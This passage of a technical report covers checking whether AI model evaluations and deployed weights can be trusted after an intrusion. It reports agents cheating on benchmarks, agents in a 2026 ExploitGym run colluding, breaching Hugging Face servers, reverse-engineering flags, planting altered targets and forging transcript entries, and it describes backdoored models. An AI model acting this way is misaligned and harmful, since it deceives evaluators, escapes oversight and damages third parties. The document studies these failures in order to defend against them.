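| NetArena | Network management | 5,030 | Scorer runs the agent's input as code |
| AgentBench | Mixed tasks | 903 | Scorer runs the agent's input as code |

In a shared environment, the agent works on the same machine as the scorer, or even in the same process, and can change the files or programs the scorer uses. Reachable answers are solutions stored where the agent can open them, such as in a local folder or on a public web page. Trusted outputs are results the scorer reads from something the agent could have written, such as a log of which tests passed.

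BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws, most of which affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. A flaw that affects every task can be enough to obtain the full score. A low result from one audit is weak evidence that the rest of a benchmark is sound. OSWorld's result, for example, rose from 73% in April to at least 90% in the second audit, probably because the search had improved.

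The researchers let BenchJack study each benchmark's source code and told it to look for flaws, so these audits show what is possible and don't imply that published scores are false. But some models have exploited such flaws in ordinary testing. Wang and colleagues cite a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench that got about a quarter of its correct answers by looking up the official fixes in the projects' version histories. Without those answers, it would have scored about 61%.

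Patching known flaws often isn't enough. When the researchers had a coding agent patch the benchmarks, almost all the original attacks stopped working. But when BenchJack audited the patched versions, its success rate fell by more than half on only four, which already had better isolation and stricter handling of results. Up to three more rounds of patching brought all four below 10%. OSWorld and WebArena reached zero, which shows only that BenchJack found no more working attacks. Patches could not fix design problems in the other benchmarks, such as having the agent and scorer share a process.

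### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent is given a program with a known vulnerability and must retrieve a secret string, called a flag, to prove that it has broken in. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are, by accident, impossible to solve in the intended way.

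OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test in supposedly isolated environments. But the agents all installed software from the same internal package service, and some discovered they could use it to leave messages for each other. OpenAI later invited two outside groups, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the package service. Between July 11 and 13 they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

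METR concluded that the agents seemed to want mainly to learn how the scorer worked and, to a lesser extent, to steal the answers. Many were already convinced that their tasks were impossible, so a legitimate solution was of little use to them. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show how to get a pass anyway. OpenAI instead emphasizes that the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. The two accounts are compatible, but METR's draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning, and it better explains why agents with impossible tasks kept going.

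Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce a valid flag for any task. They did not rely on this because they believed the scorer would also check their transcripts and disqualify flags obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so an agent that submitted a generated flag would have passed without breaking into anything. Its score would have looked like evidence of hacking skill.

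The agents also tried to replace the test's target programs with easier versions. They built these and seem to have got them into the package service's cache, but METR never saw the service deliver one to a test. If a test had received one, even a scorer that worked correctly would have given false passes.

### How scoring rules change a result

If some of the tested model's successes came from cheating, changing how the scorer counts them may be enough to falsify the score, without inventing any answers. In June, the way such successes were counted affected METR's (2026) measurement of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models later involved in the breach. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

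METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). That interval is so wide because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

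The model and its recorded attempts were the same in all three calculations. An auditor given only the 270-hour figure and the transcripts might confirm that every recorded success had passed its test and still be misled about what the model could do. Before the run, the firm should therefore write down how it will treat cheating, crashes and missing answers, and keep that document with the answer key. It should also save the transcripts, because an intruder could alter the software used to detect cheating.

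### Trusting trust and diverse double-compiling

After a break-in, the firm might decide to reinstall its harness from clean source code. Thompson's 1984 lecture explains why this may not work. He described an altered compiler that added a backdoor when it compiled the login command, and added the instructions for both tricks when it compiled the compiler's own source code. Someone who distrusted the compiler could inspect its source, find nothing wrong and rebuild it, but the new compiler would contain the same tricks because the old one had compiled it. Thompson concluded that people cannot fully trust code they did not create themselves, and that checking the source does not protect them from an untrusted tool.

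David A. Wheeler published a reply in 2005 called *diverse double-compiling*, which uses a second compiler to check the first. Let s be the source code of the suspect compiler and A the runnable program that supposedly came from it. T is an unrelated compiler for the same programming language. The check has three steps:

1. Compile s with T. The result, B, has different bytes from A because T translates code in its own way, but if T is honest, B behaves as s specifies.
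2. Compile s with B, and call the result C.
3. Compile s with A to confirm that A reproduces itself, then compare A with C bit by bit.

If A has not been tampered with, A and B are translations of the same program and must produce the same output from the same input, so C must be identical to A. If A contains a hidden trick, C will lack it and the two files will differ. Wheeler's method requires the compiler to give the same output every time, so details such as timestamps must not vary. T must also contain no trick that affects the test. T can have bugs or even unrelated backdoors, but to escape detection, an attacker has to alter both A and T in matching ways. A match shows only that A corresponds to s, so somebody still has to read s to find out whether it is harmless.

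Scoring is the step of an evaluation best suited to checking by independent duplication. Suppose two teams each write a scorer from the same written rules, using different programming languages, operating systems and packages, and both scorers mark the same 10,000 stored answers. The marks depend only on the answers, the key and the rules, so two correct scorers must agree on every question, and even one disagreement needs an explanation. To change the marks undetected, an intruder would have to alter both scorers in the same way.

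The rules must be very precise for this to work. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) scored one model's answers to a set of school maths problems three times, each time using a different rule for finding the final number. The measured accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. If the firm's teams interpreted vague rules differently, the gap between their scores could be larger than the effect of any tampering.

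The comparison is much weaker if each team also generates its own set of answers from the model. In another of Verma's experiments, increasing the limit on answer length from 8 to 1,024 tokens raised accuracy from 0.08% to 93.18%. Teams can agree on a setting like that, but other differences are harder to remove. Verma cites a study in which the same weights scored up to 16.6 percentage points apart on five inference engines, the programs that run a model. Some of the gap came from default settings that the testers could have corrected, and some from numerical differences caused by speed optimisations. Even two runs on one machine can differ on more than 1% of the marks. An intruder's changes to 50 answers out of 10,000 could pass for this normal variation, whereas Wheeler's comparison would reveal a single altered bit.

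Wheeler's check also ties a compiler to source code that people can read (s), but a model's weights have no readable equivalent. If two separately built harnesses both give the assistant 90%, the firm has good reason to believe that this file scores 90% on these questions. But a backdoor in the file would be present in both tests and could go undetected in both.

### Isolated scoring and outside logs

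Wang and colleagues turned their findings into a 30-question checklist for benchmark designers. In it, they recommend running the scorer outside the agent's environment, keeping the answers out of that environment, and copying the agent's work elsewhere before inspecting it. The firm could use one machine to run the assistant, a second to run the programs it writes, and a third to hold the answer key and compute the marks.

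The third machine should not trust a report from the second machine that a program passed, because the program may have taken over the second machine and written the report. Instead, the third machine can send inputs, receive the program's outputs and compare them with expected outputs that only it has. A program that takes over the second machine still has to supply the right outputs to pass. This works well for a function that sorts a list, but less well for tasks such as reducing memory use, where the machine that runs the code has to supply the measurement.

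Isolation also depends on every service that the machines share. The ExploitGym agents had separate containers but installed packages from the same place with the same credentials. Separating the firm's three machines would also not stop an intruder who had an administrator's password for all of them, so different people should administer the scoring machine.

Logs are safer on a machine that neither the tested model nor the test machine's administrator can change. During the July incident, some agents realised that they could edit the logs inside their own containers, but correctly concluded that those logs were not the authoritative record. In the period METR studied, it found no sign that any agent had altered its stored transcript.

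Sending a log elsewhere cannot correct an entry that was false when the machine created it. Some agents developed a way to make the transcript show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained such entries. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique, though METR notes that better forgeries would have been harder to detect. The firm can reduce this risk by recording events at more than one point. For example, network equipment might record a connection that the test machine's log leaves out.

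Someone also has to act on the records. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On July 5, after the service failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline, applied fixes and resumed the cyber tests on July 7. The next day, the agents found another way to communicate.

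### When repeat runs count as independent

Suppose the firm runs its test three times and gets 90.1%, 89.8% and 90.0%. If all three runs used one compromised disk image (a saved copy of a machine's software, used to start new machines), the same altered harness produced all three scores, so their agreement should not reassure the firm. The harness could even have added the small differences to make the scores look natural.

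A simple calculation shows how little the extra runs add. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 20% chance that the intruder damaged the assistant and, separately, a 10% chance that the test image is compromised. A clean image always fails a damaged assistant, a compromised image passes everything, and a sound assistant always passes. After one pass, the chance that the assistant is damaged falls to

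(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%.

Two more passes on the same image leave the figure at 2.4%, because a compromised image that passed the assistant once will pass it every time. The extra runs do average out random variation in the assistant's answers, but that was not the main concern.

If the firm instead uses three unrelated machines, each with its own 10% chance of being compromised, a damaged assistant passes all three only if all three are compromised. The probability of that is 0.1³, or 0.1%, and the chance of damage after three passes falls to about 0.025%. Suppose, though, that the three machines share one software package, and there is a 2% chance that an intruder has altered it and thereby compromised all of them. The chance that all three give false passes rises from 0.1% to about 2.1%, and the chance of damage after three passes is about 0.5%, roughly twenty times higher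 than without the shared package. Adding a fourth or fifth machine with the same package would hardly reduce that chance.

The parties who repeat the test should therefore use different credentials, administrators, software and cloud accounts, and should get the weights from the production machines by separate routes. Even then, the 0.025% is optimistic, because an intruder who breaks into one machine has a reason to go after the others.

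Full independence is hard to achieve. The outside investigators of the July breach worked at OpenAI's offices with transcripts that OpenAI had selected. METR partly checked the selection by taking a random sample of 100 messages and looking for the agents that had written them. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. There was far too much text for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. They say they saw no specific case of it lying but are not confident they would have noticed.

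Contracts can also limit what an outside tester reports. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's June evaluation before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. If the firm commissions outside tests, it could let the testers publish the score and the hash of the tested file without the firm's approval.

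### Altered models as controls

The firm can also check the evaluation by submitting models it has deliberately altered. The simplest control is a program that returns an empty answer to every question. It should score zero, and any higher score indicates a fault in the scorer. For example, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that an agent could pass tasks by doing nothing in τ-bench, a test of agents that talk to users and call tools.

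A harness that an intruder has altered might correctly give an empty model a zero and still falsify the assistant's score, so the firm also needs controls that resemble the real model. It could take a clean copy of the assistant and add a small program that replaces its answers to 1,000 randomly chosen questions in a 10,000-question test with wrong ones. If the original got 900 of those right, those 900 marks should change, nearly all the others should stay the same, and the score should fall from 90% to about 81%. If the harness still reports 90%, it is broken or compromised.

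Other controls can test whether the evaluation detects hidden behaviour. For example, the firm could train a copy of the model to add a harmless marker to the code it writes whenever a certain library name appears, and include that name in a few test questions. If the testers don't report the marker, they would probably miss a harmful addition of the same kind.

The people and software running the test should not know which submissions are controls. A compromised harness could recognise the deployed assistant by its hash and falsify only that result. To prevent this, the firm can make a trivial change to every file it submits, so that none has a hash the intruder has seen. It can also vary the file names and the order of the runs. The changes should not affect the answers, and the firm has to keep a private record of which submission is which.

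If the firm submits 20 altered models as controls and the test flags all of them, the firm can be 95% confident that the test would miss fewer than about 14% of alterations like these. The figure does not apply to other kinds of alteration, and it assumes that the harness treats the controls and the real assistant alike. An intruder who altered the assistant could program the harness to recognise it by its behaviour. For example, the harness could send each model the secret trigger first and falsify the score only if the model responds. None of the controls would respond to that trigger, so the harness would score all 20 correctly.

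## Hashes, signatures and build records

The tests described so far all measure whichever file the machine has loaded. To connect a result to one particular file, the firm needs a record of that file's exact bytes, made before the break-in and kept where the intruder could not change it. Linux distributions have signed their software packages for decades, as Nesbitt (2026) recounts in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*. Since 2025, some AI companies have signed their models too.

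### Signing a model release

A released model is a folder of files, including the weights (often in several parts), the tokenizer, the configuration and the chat template. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to sign the whole folder. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The publisher's software works in four steps:

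1. It computes a hash of each file, usually with a method called SHA-256. Finding a different file with the same 256-bit hash would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far more than any computer could make.
2. It lists the path and hash of every file in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key, so that one signature covers the whole list.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, which leaves the model's own files unchanged.

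The user's software first checks the signature with the publisher's public key, then hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the list. The documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*, the project's own tool, gives this order. The signature check comes first because the list could be forged. Both checks must come before the model is loaded, because some file formats can run code as they load. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the process on a small IBM model. The check passed on the original folder and failed after the tester deleted one configuration file.

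Signing each file separately would be weaker because an attacker could combine the current weights with a chat template from an older release. Every file would have a genuine signature, even though the publisher never released that combination.

Publishers also have to protect their private keys, because anyone who copies one can sign files until somebody notices. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys. The signer logs in through an identity provider such as GitHub, and the software creates a new key pair. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, then issues a short-lived certificate that links the public key to the signer's identity. The software signs the manifest, and a public log called Rekor stores a dated entry for the signature. Rekor is append-only, so its operators cannot change or delete old entries without leaving evidence.

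Anyone with an account can sign a model in this way, so a valid signature means little unless the user specifies whose signature to expect. The commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore require the expected signer's identity and identity provider. The firm should get these from a source other than the download page, since an attacker who can replace the model can probably edit the page too.

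Someone can still sign a bad file, but the log makes the signature discoverable. A publisher, or a thief with the publisher's login, could sign two versions of a model and send one of them to a single victim. Both signatures would be in the log, where the publisher or a researcher could find them. Google, which helped develop the signing software, therefore slightly overstates the protection when it argues that the log ensures every user gets the same model.

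Nvidia has used the OpenSSF format since March 2025 for all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* (2025). It signs each version with its own private key, and customers check the signature with a public certificate. The company says it was the first major model hub to offer this.

If the firm had signed its assistant through Sigstore before the break-in, it would now have a dated record on a system the intruder did not control. An unsigned hash stored next to the weights is no substitute, because an attacker can replace both. Dhekne (2026) points this out in *Modelstamp*, which describes a tool of the same name for checking models before they load.

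### Checking a large file as it is read

An ordinary hash covers the whole file, so the software has to read all of it before using any of it. In Dhekne's benchmark, checking took about 3.3 seconds per gibibyte (slightly more than a gigabyte). At that speed, the firm's 14 GB would take about 43 seconds. The delay is tolerable, but someone could change the file after the check and before the model loads.

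A *hash tree*, also called a Merkle tree, allows the system to check each piece at the moment it reads it. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models for customers, describes using one for model weights. The software splits the file into blocks of 4,096 bytes and hashes each block. It then puts the hashes into groups of 128, hashes each group, and repeats this until only one hash, called the root, is left. For the firm's file, the number of hashes at each level would be

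3.4 million → 26,703 → 209 → 2 → 1.

To check a block, the system hashes it and confirms that the result appears in the stored group for that block. It then hashes that group, looks for the result one level up, and continues to the root. This takes five short calculations. Changing any block would change its hash and every hash above it, including the root. An attacker could recompute the whole tree to fit an altered file, but the root would be different, so the firm only has to protect the 32-byte root.

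On Linux, a part of the operating system called dm-verity does this automatically. If a block doesn't match, the program that loads the model gets an error instead of the data. By Tinfoil's own measurements, the tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the files, which would be about 110 MB for the firm's files. Tinfoil also found that loading a model from fast storage took about 80% longer, but answering prompts was no slower, because the system checks blocks only as it reads them from the disk. For the same reason, dm-verity would not detect a change to the weights once they are in the processor's memory.

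Rekor also uses a hash tree. Sigstore can show that an entry is in the log by supplying the hashes along its path to the root, so users don't have to download the log. If the tree joins hashes in pairs, this takes only about 30 hashes for a log with a billion entries.

### Records of how a file was made

A signed manifest identifies a file but doesn't show where it came from. Build records are signed statements about the process that produced a file. They help establish whether it was the right file in the first place, which a hash does not, as Nesbitt argues in *Signing is for the bad days* (2026).

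The most common format is in-toto. For each step, it records the hashes of the inputs, the command that ran and the hashes of the outputs. The firm's records might look like this, with two characters standing in for each full hash.

| Step | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Base model (a1), training data (b2) | Full-precision assistant (c3) |
| Conversion | Full-precision assistant (c3) | 4-bit assistant (d4) |
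| Evaluation | 4-bit assistant (d4), test file (e5) | Test report (f6) |

An auditor checks that the hash of each step's input matches the hash of the previous step's output. If the intruder swapped the assistant after fine-tuning and before conversion, the conversion record would show an input other than c3. The last row also links the 90% result to a particular file, so a mismatch would show if someone attached the report to a different file.

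SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades build processes by how hard their records are to forge. Level 1 requires only that a record exists. At Level 2, a hosted build service must sign the record, and at Level 3 that service must also keep its signing keys out of reach of the jobs it runs. A training script altered by an intruder could then still produce a bad model, but it could not sign a false record of how the model was made.

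The auditor also needs a policy that states which steps must have happened and whose keys may sign them. Help Net Security's *Witness* (2026) describes a free tool that runs a build command, records it in this format and checks the records against a signed policy. The tool's tutorial uses one key to sign both the build record and the policy. In real use, anyone who stole that key could forge both, so the firm should use separate keys held by different people.

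Tan and colleagues propose similar records for model training, covering dataset versions, training scripts, software libraries, settings and logs. Before a model enters a trusted system, a gate would check these records and admit the model, block it or quarantine it for a person to review. The paper describes only a design and a test plan, so there is no evidence yet of how many attacks the gate would stop or how often it would block or quarantine a sound model.

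### Conversions break the match

Compressing the assistant to 4 bits per weight changes its hash whether or not someone tampers with the file during the conversion, so the changed hash alone doesn't show whether tampering occurred.

The firm can check the served file by rebuilding it from the signed original on a clean machine, with the same software and settings. Some conversion methods run sample text through the model to decide how to round the weights, so the rebuild has to use the same sample text. If the two files' hashes match, the served file is what the conversion software produces from the signed original. An attacker could still have corrupted both machines or the conversion software.

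Exact rebuilds take some care, because a timestamp in the file or a different order of its parts is enough to change the hash. Tinfoil's packaging tool avoids this by fixing the exact version of the model it downloads and arranging the folder in a standard way, so that anyone can repeat the process for a public model and get the same root hash. If small numerical differences remain, the firm can compare the two files weight by weight and investigate any weights that differ by more than one rounding step. This greatly limits the changes an attacker could hide but doesn't rule them out.

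Fine-tuning is harder to repeat exactly, because large training runs on graphics processors often give slightly different weights each time. When the firm can't reproduce the weights, it has to rely on a signed record of the process. A conversion can be recorded in the same way, with the person who made the 4-bit file signing a statement that lists the hash of the input, the tool, the settings and the hash of the output. This restores the link to the original release, but only if that person was honest and their machine was not compromised. A rebuild lets the firm check the conversion independently.

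Neither method carries the test score over to the converted file, which still needs its own test.

### What the manifest leaves out

A manifest detects changes only in the components it lists. Su and colleagues measured the effect of this limitation in DIB-Bench, the benchmark whose output tests missed many altered deployments. They gave each deployment a manifest with hashes for the model and tokenizer, system prompt, tools, retrieved documents, software dependencies and output processing.

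The manifest check flagged all six kinds of alteration in all nine runs, identified the changed component, and passed every clean deployment. This is expected, since changing a listed component changes its hash. The researchers learned more from changes that were harmless or that the manifest didn't cover. They tested each of these on Qwen2.5-7B with 120 ordinary tasks.

| Change | In the manifest? | Manifest check | Ordinary tasks with a changed result |
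|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt reworded | Yes | Failed | 0% |
| Minor update to a dependency | Yes | Failed | 0% |
| More randomness in word choice | No | Passed | 33.3% |
| Instruction added through the chat template | No | Passed | 77.5% |
| Instruction with a hidden trigger added through the chat template | No | Passed | 0% |

The altered deployment in the last row passed both the manifest check and the output test. When the researchers gave it 58 tasks that contained the trigger, 86.2% of its outputs were harmful. Hashing the chat template would have exposed the change, and Su and colleagues recommend including it in the manifest. They also suggest that evaluation reports state which components the manifest covers and how the tester obtained each hash.

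The top two rows show the drawback of a longer list. A failed check means only that something changed, so someone has to review every mismatch, and a firm that edits its prompt each week will have a mismatch to review each week. Modelstamp reduces false alarms by comparing only the software libraries it classes as relevant to the model. In 14 controlled scenarios, it flagged changes to relevant libraries and ignored changes to unrelated ones. But an attacker can hide a change in any component the firm leaves out to avoid false alarms. For a deployed assistant, it seems safer to list everything that can affect an answer and to have a second person sign each approved change.

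The DIB-Bench experiments assume that the manifest is genuine, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attackers who can forge it. An intruder who could edit the system prompt on the firm's server could probably also edit an unsigned manifest stored there.

### Matching a published evaluation to a hosted model

The firm can hash its own model files, but people who use a model over the internet usually don't have access to them. They get a model name, and the company can change what that name refers to. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models and seven hosts that run models from several developers, to find out whether an outsider could connect a published safety evaluation to the model being served.

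Seven of the nine companies published numerical safety results, and all nine offered versioned model names. But only Anthropic named the exact version it had evaluated. The researchers gave it only partial credit because some of its dangerous-capability results were the highest scores from several internal versions. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model being served was the one evaluated.

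OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while its programming interface offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report doesn't specify which dated version produced the results. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases in nineteen months. Hosts can add further differences, such as in numerical precision. Together AI disclosed the precision at which it served an open OpenAI model, but Groq, which served the same weights, did not.

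The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall say that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the served version is identical. This is true only if Replicate is honest, because customers see the hash it reports and not the weights. Content hashes also prevent the more common problem of an honest company changing a model without changing its name.

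One researcher did all the scoring. The other checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score the companies independently, so another rater might have reached somewhat different totals. The finding that no company allowed outside confirmation is more reliable, because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples. But they used public documents and ordinary customer access, and the companies may keep better records internally.

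Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, studied a field in OpenAI's responses that is meant to identify the configuration behind an answer. They collected 69,600 observations of six model names over two months. The identifier was not stable for any of them, including the dated versions. Some of the changes may have been routine maintenance that did not affect the answers, but an auditor could not use the field to establish that the system was still the one they had tested.

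### Provenance before behaviour

In October 2026, Microsoft and Nvidia published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models on their own machines. Scovetta (2026) introduced it in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the guidance advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means using signatures to confirm that a file is the one its developer published, and only then testing what it does. The guidance argues that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." If a model has no signature, it advises the company to record the model's integrity as an open risk.

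Checking a model file's hash before testing the model makes sense, because test results for an unidentified file can't be compared with the developer's results or reused for another copy. The check takes little computation and detects the changes that tests are most likely to miss. Help Net Security describes a backdoor called BadEngram, which researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. If the developer had signed the original, a hash comparison would reveal that change as easily as a change to every weight.

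A valid signature on a model that someone poisoned before signing proves only the model's origin. Google acknowledges a similar limit, saying that signing protects users as long as the training infrastructure has not been compromised. An attacker can also train a backdoored model and publish it with a valid signature under their own name. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, built a backdoored model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. The model leaked a project's credentials when the trigger appeared, and if ProjectDiscovery had signed it, the signature would still have been valid.

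Knowing a model's origin is still useful when the model turns out to be bad. If a supplier announces that one release was poisoned, the firm can search its manifests for that file's hash and its build records for any models derived from it. The firm still has to test the assistant's behaviour. Nvidia evidently agrees, since in December it released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for evaluating models and reducing the risks found, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*.

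### Stolen keys

If the firm kept its signing key on the breached server, the intruder could sign an altered assistant, and it would pass every check. Software registries have the same problem. Nesbitt notes that a release uploaded with a stolen access token gets the same registry signature as a real one. Debian, a Linux distribution, is less exposed because it builds packages on its own machines from source code that a vetted group uploads. Most model developers work more like people who publish packages on an open registry, since they train a model on their own machines and upload the result.

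A public log limits the damage from a stolen key. Suppose the firm signed the assistant in March and the intruder stole the key in June. Without a log, the intruder could sign an altered file and date the signature March. If the firm accepts only signatures that appear in the log, the intruder's signature will be dated June or later. The firm can then reject everything signed after the earliest possible date of the theft and re-sign its clean files with a new key. It also has to watch the log for signatures in its own name, or it might not learn of the forgery until a customer did.

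Sigstore's short-lived certificates give attackers less to steal, but attackers can target the signer's login instead. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a Sigstore flaw that let an attacker gain permanent signing access with a single stolen login token. Many projects let an automated workflow sign releases, and an intruder who takes over the workflow can sign without stealing a key.

The firm could require signatures from two of three people whose keys are on separate devices. If each key has an independent 5% chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief gets at least two is

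3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%.

This helps only if the three people check what they sign. If they all approve whatever file the build server sends them, an intruder on that server can get a tampered file signed without stealing their keys.

Some tools use the same secret key to create and check the evidence. Modelstamp offers this as an option, and Dhekne's experiments confirmed that anyone with the key can forge a valid record. The firm's server would need the key to check the model, so the intruder would have found it there. With public-key signatures, the server needs only the public key, which can't be used to sign.

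Dhekne also confirmed that an old file passes if the attacker restores its old record with it. This attack works against public-key signatures too. An intruder could replace the assistant with last year's version, which has a genuine signature and perhaps a known flaw. The firm should therefore check for the exact version it intends to run, not just for a valid signature.

### Verifying on a breached machine

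A signature check run on the breached server is no more reliable than a hash computed there. Even if the verification program is genuine, the intruder can change the public key or signer's name it expects. The hash tree has the same weakness, because the operating system does the checking and an intruder with full control of that system can turn the check off.

The firm should therefore verify the files on a clean machine. Witness, for example, can check build records on a computer with no network connection if it has the file, the signed policy and the right public key. The policy and key must not come from the breached server.

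The breached server could also send the clean machine the original file while continuing to serve the altered version. It is safer to shut the server down, connect its disk to the clean machine and read the file directly. If the file's hash matches the one in the signed manifest, the file on the disk is the one the firm released. A match doesn't rule out a change that the intruder made only in memory, because the shutdown would have erased it.

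## Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs

To check the assistant while it is running, the firm needs evidence that an intruder with full control of the operating system could not fake, and some processors can provide it. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's owner. In *remote attestation*, the TEE signs a statement identifying the software it loaded, and someone on another machine can check that statement.

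A zero-knowledge proof of inference serves a similar purpose without special hardware. It proves mathematically that particular weights produced a particular answer, and it reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the answer itself reveals. For large models, it is still far too slow to use on every answer.

### How remote attestation works

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe how to build an attested service for a language model. For the firm's assistant, the steps would be:

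1. The server starts a confidential virtual machine, an isolated system whose memory the processor encrypts. The processor hashes the core of the operating system, the start-up files and the start-up settings. The result is the *measurement*.
2. A program in the start-up files checks the disk against a hash in the start-up settings. The measurement therefore also covers the rest of the operating system and the inference program, which runs the model.
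3. The inference program hashes the weights as it loads them and stops if the hash is not the expected one.
4. The inference program creates a pair of keys. The private key never leaves the TEE.
5. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and the public key. Its signing key has a certificate from the manufacturer.
6. The customer's software, acting as the verifier, checks the signature and the certificate, compares the measurement with the expected value, and opens an encrypted connection using the public key in the report.

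The measured software or settings must include the expected hash of the weights, because the same inference program can load any model. A host then cannot load different weights without changing the measurement. With this in place, customers who checked the attestation report could have detected the 53-hour swap of a hosted DeepSeek model described earlier.

The keys tie the answers to the measured machine. Without them, a dishonest host could forward a genuine report from one server and answer from another. The verifier also sends a random number that the processor must include in the signed report, so the host can't reuse a report saved from before a break-in.

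The expected measurement has to come from somewhere other than the server. Cai and colleagues recommend publishing the inference program's source code, so that outsiders can build it and calculate the expected measurement. The weights can stay private. Customers then can't recompute the weights' hash, but they can check that the hash behind a model's name never changes.

### Processors and graphics processors together

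Language models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential computing mode, but according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), it works only with a protected virtual machine on the main processor. The two chips encrypt the data that passes between them. The verifier needs a report from each chip, because the main processor's measurement doesn't establish that the GPU is genuine or in its protected mode. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected services on many machines, combines the two reports into one, with the main processor as the basis of trust.

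Large models need several GPUs, which early versions of this technology did not support. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer system that also encrypts the links between GPUs.

Cai and colleagues measured the overhead of this protection by serving Llama-3-8B, a model about the size of the firm's assistant, on one Nvidia H100.

| Measurement | Requests at once | Without TEE | With TEE | Cost of protection |
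|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% longer |
| Delay before the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% longer |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% fewer |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% fewer |

The last row matters most for a busy service, because providers charge by the token and handle many requests at once. *πCreds* (2026) attributes most of the overhead to moving data between the two chips rather than to computation. The measurements cover one model on one GPU, so they are a fair guide for the firm but not for a model spread over many GPUs.

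### Attested evaluations

A TEE can run evaluations as well as services. The signed report then identifies the model, questions and scoring software that produced a result, a link missing from the firm's 90% report. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed and tested a way to do this when the developer won't share its weights and the auditor won't share its questions.

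The TEE starts from published software and creates a key pair, and the processor signs a report that includes the public key. The developer and the auditor each check this report. The developer then encrypts the weights with the public key and sends them to the TEE, and the auditor does the same with the questions and the scoring program. Inside the TEE, the scoring program runs in a sandbox, which stops it or the model from interfering with the software that takes the measurements. The scoring program outputs one overall result. The processor signs a statement containing this result and the hashes of the weights, questions and scoring program, and the TEE publishes the statement in a public log.

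Users get a similar guarantee for the live service. Before it accepts prompts, a TEE loads the weights and checks their hash against the published statement. Each answer comes with a signed record that links it to the prompt, the model and the model's test result. A user who gets a harmful answer could later use this record to show a regulator that an audited model produced it.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE that could not use a GPU. They ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared it with the same model outside the enclave and with a 16-bit version on a GPU. The accuracy figures are for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

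| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
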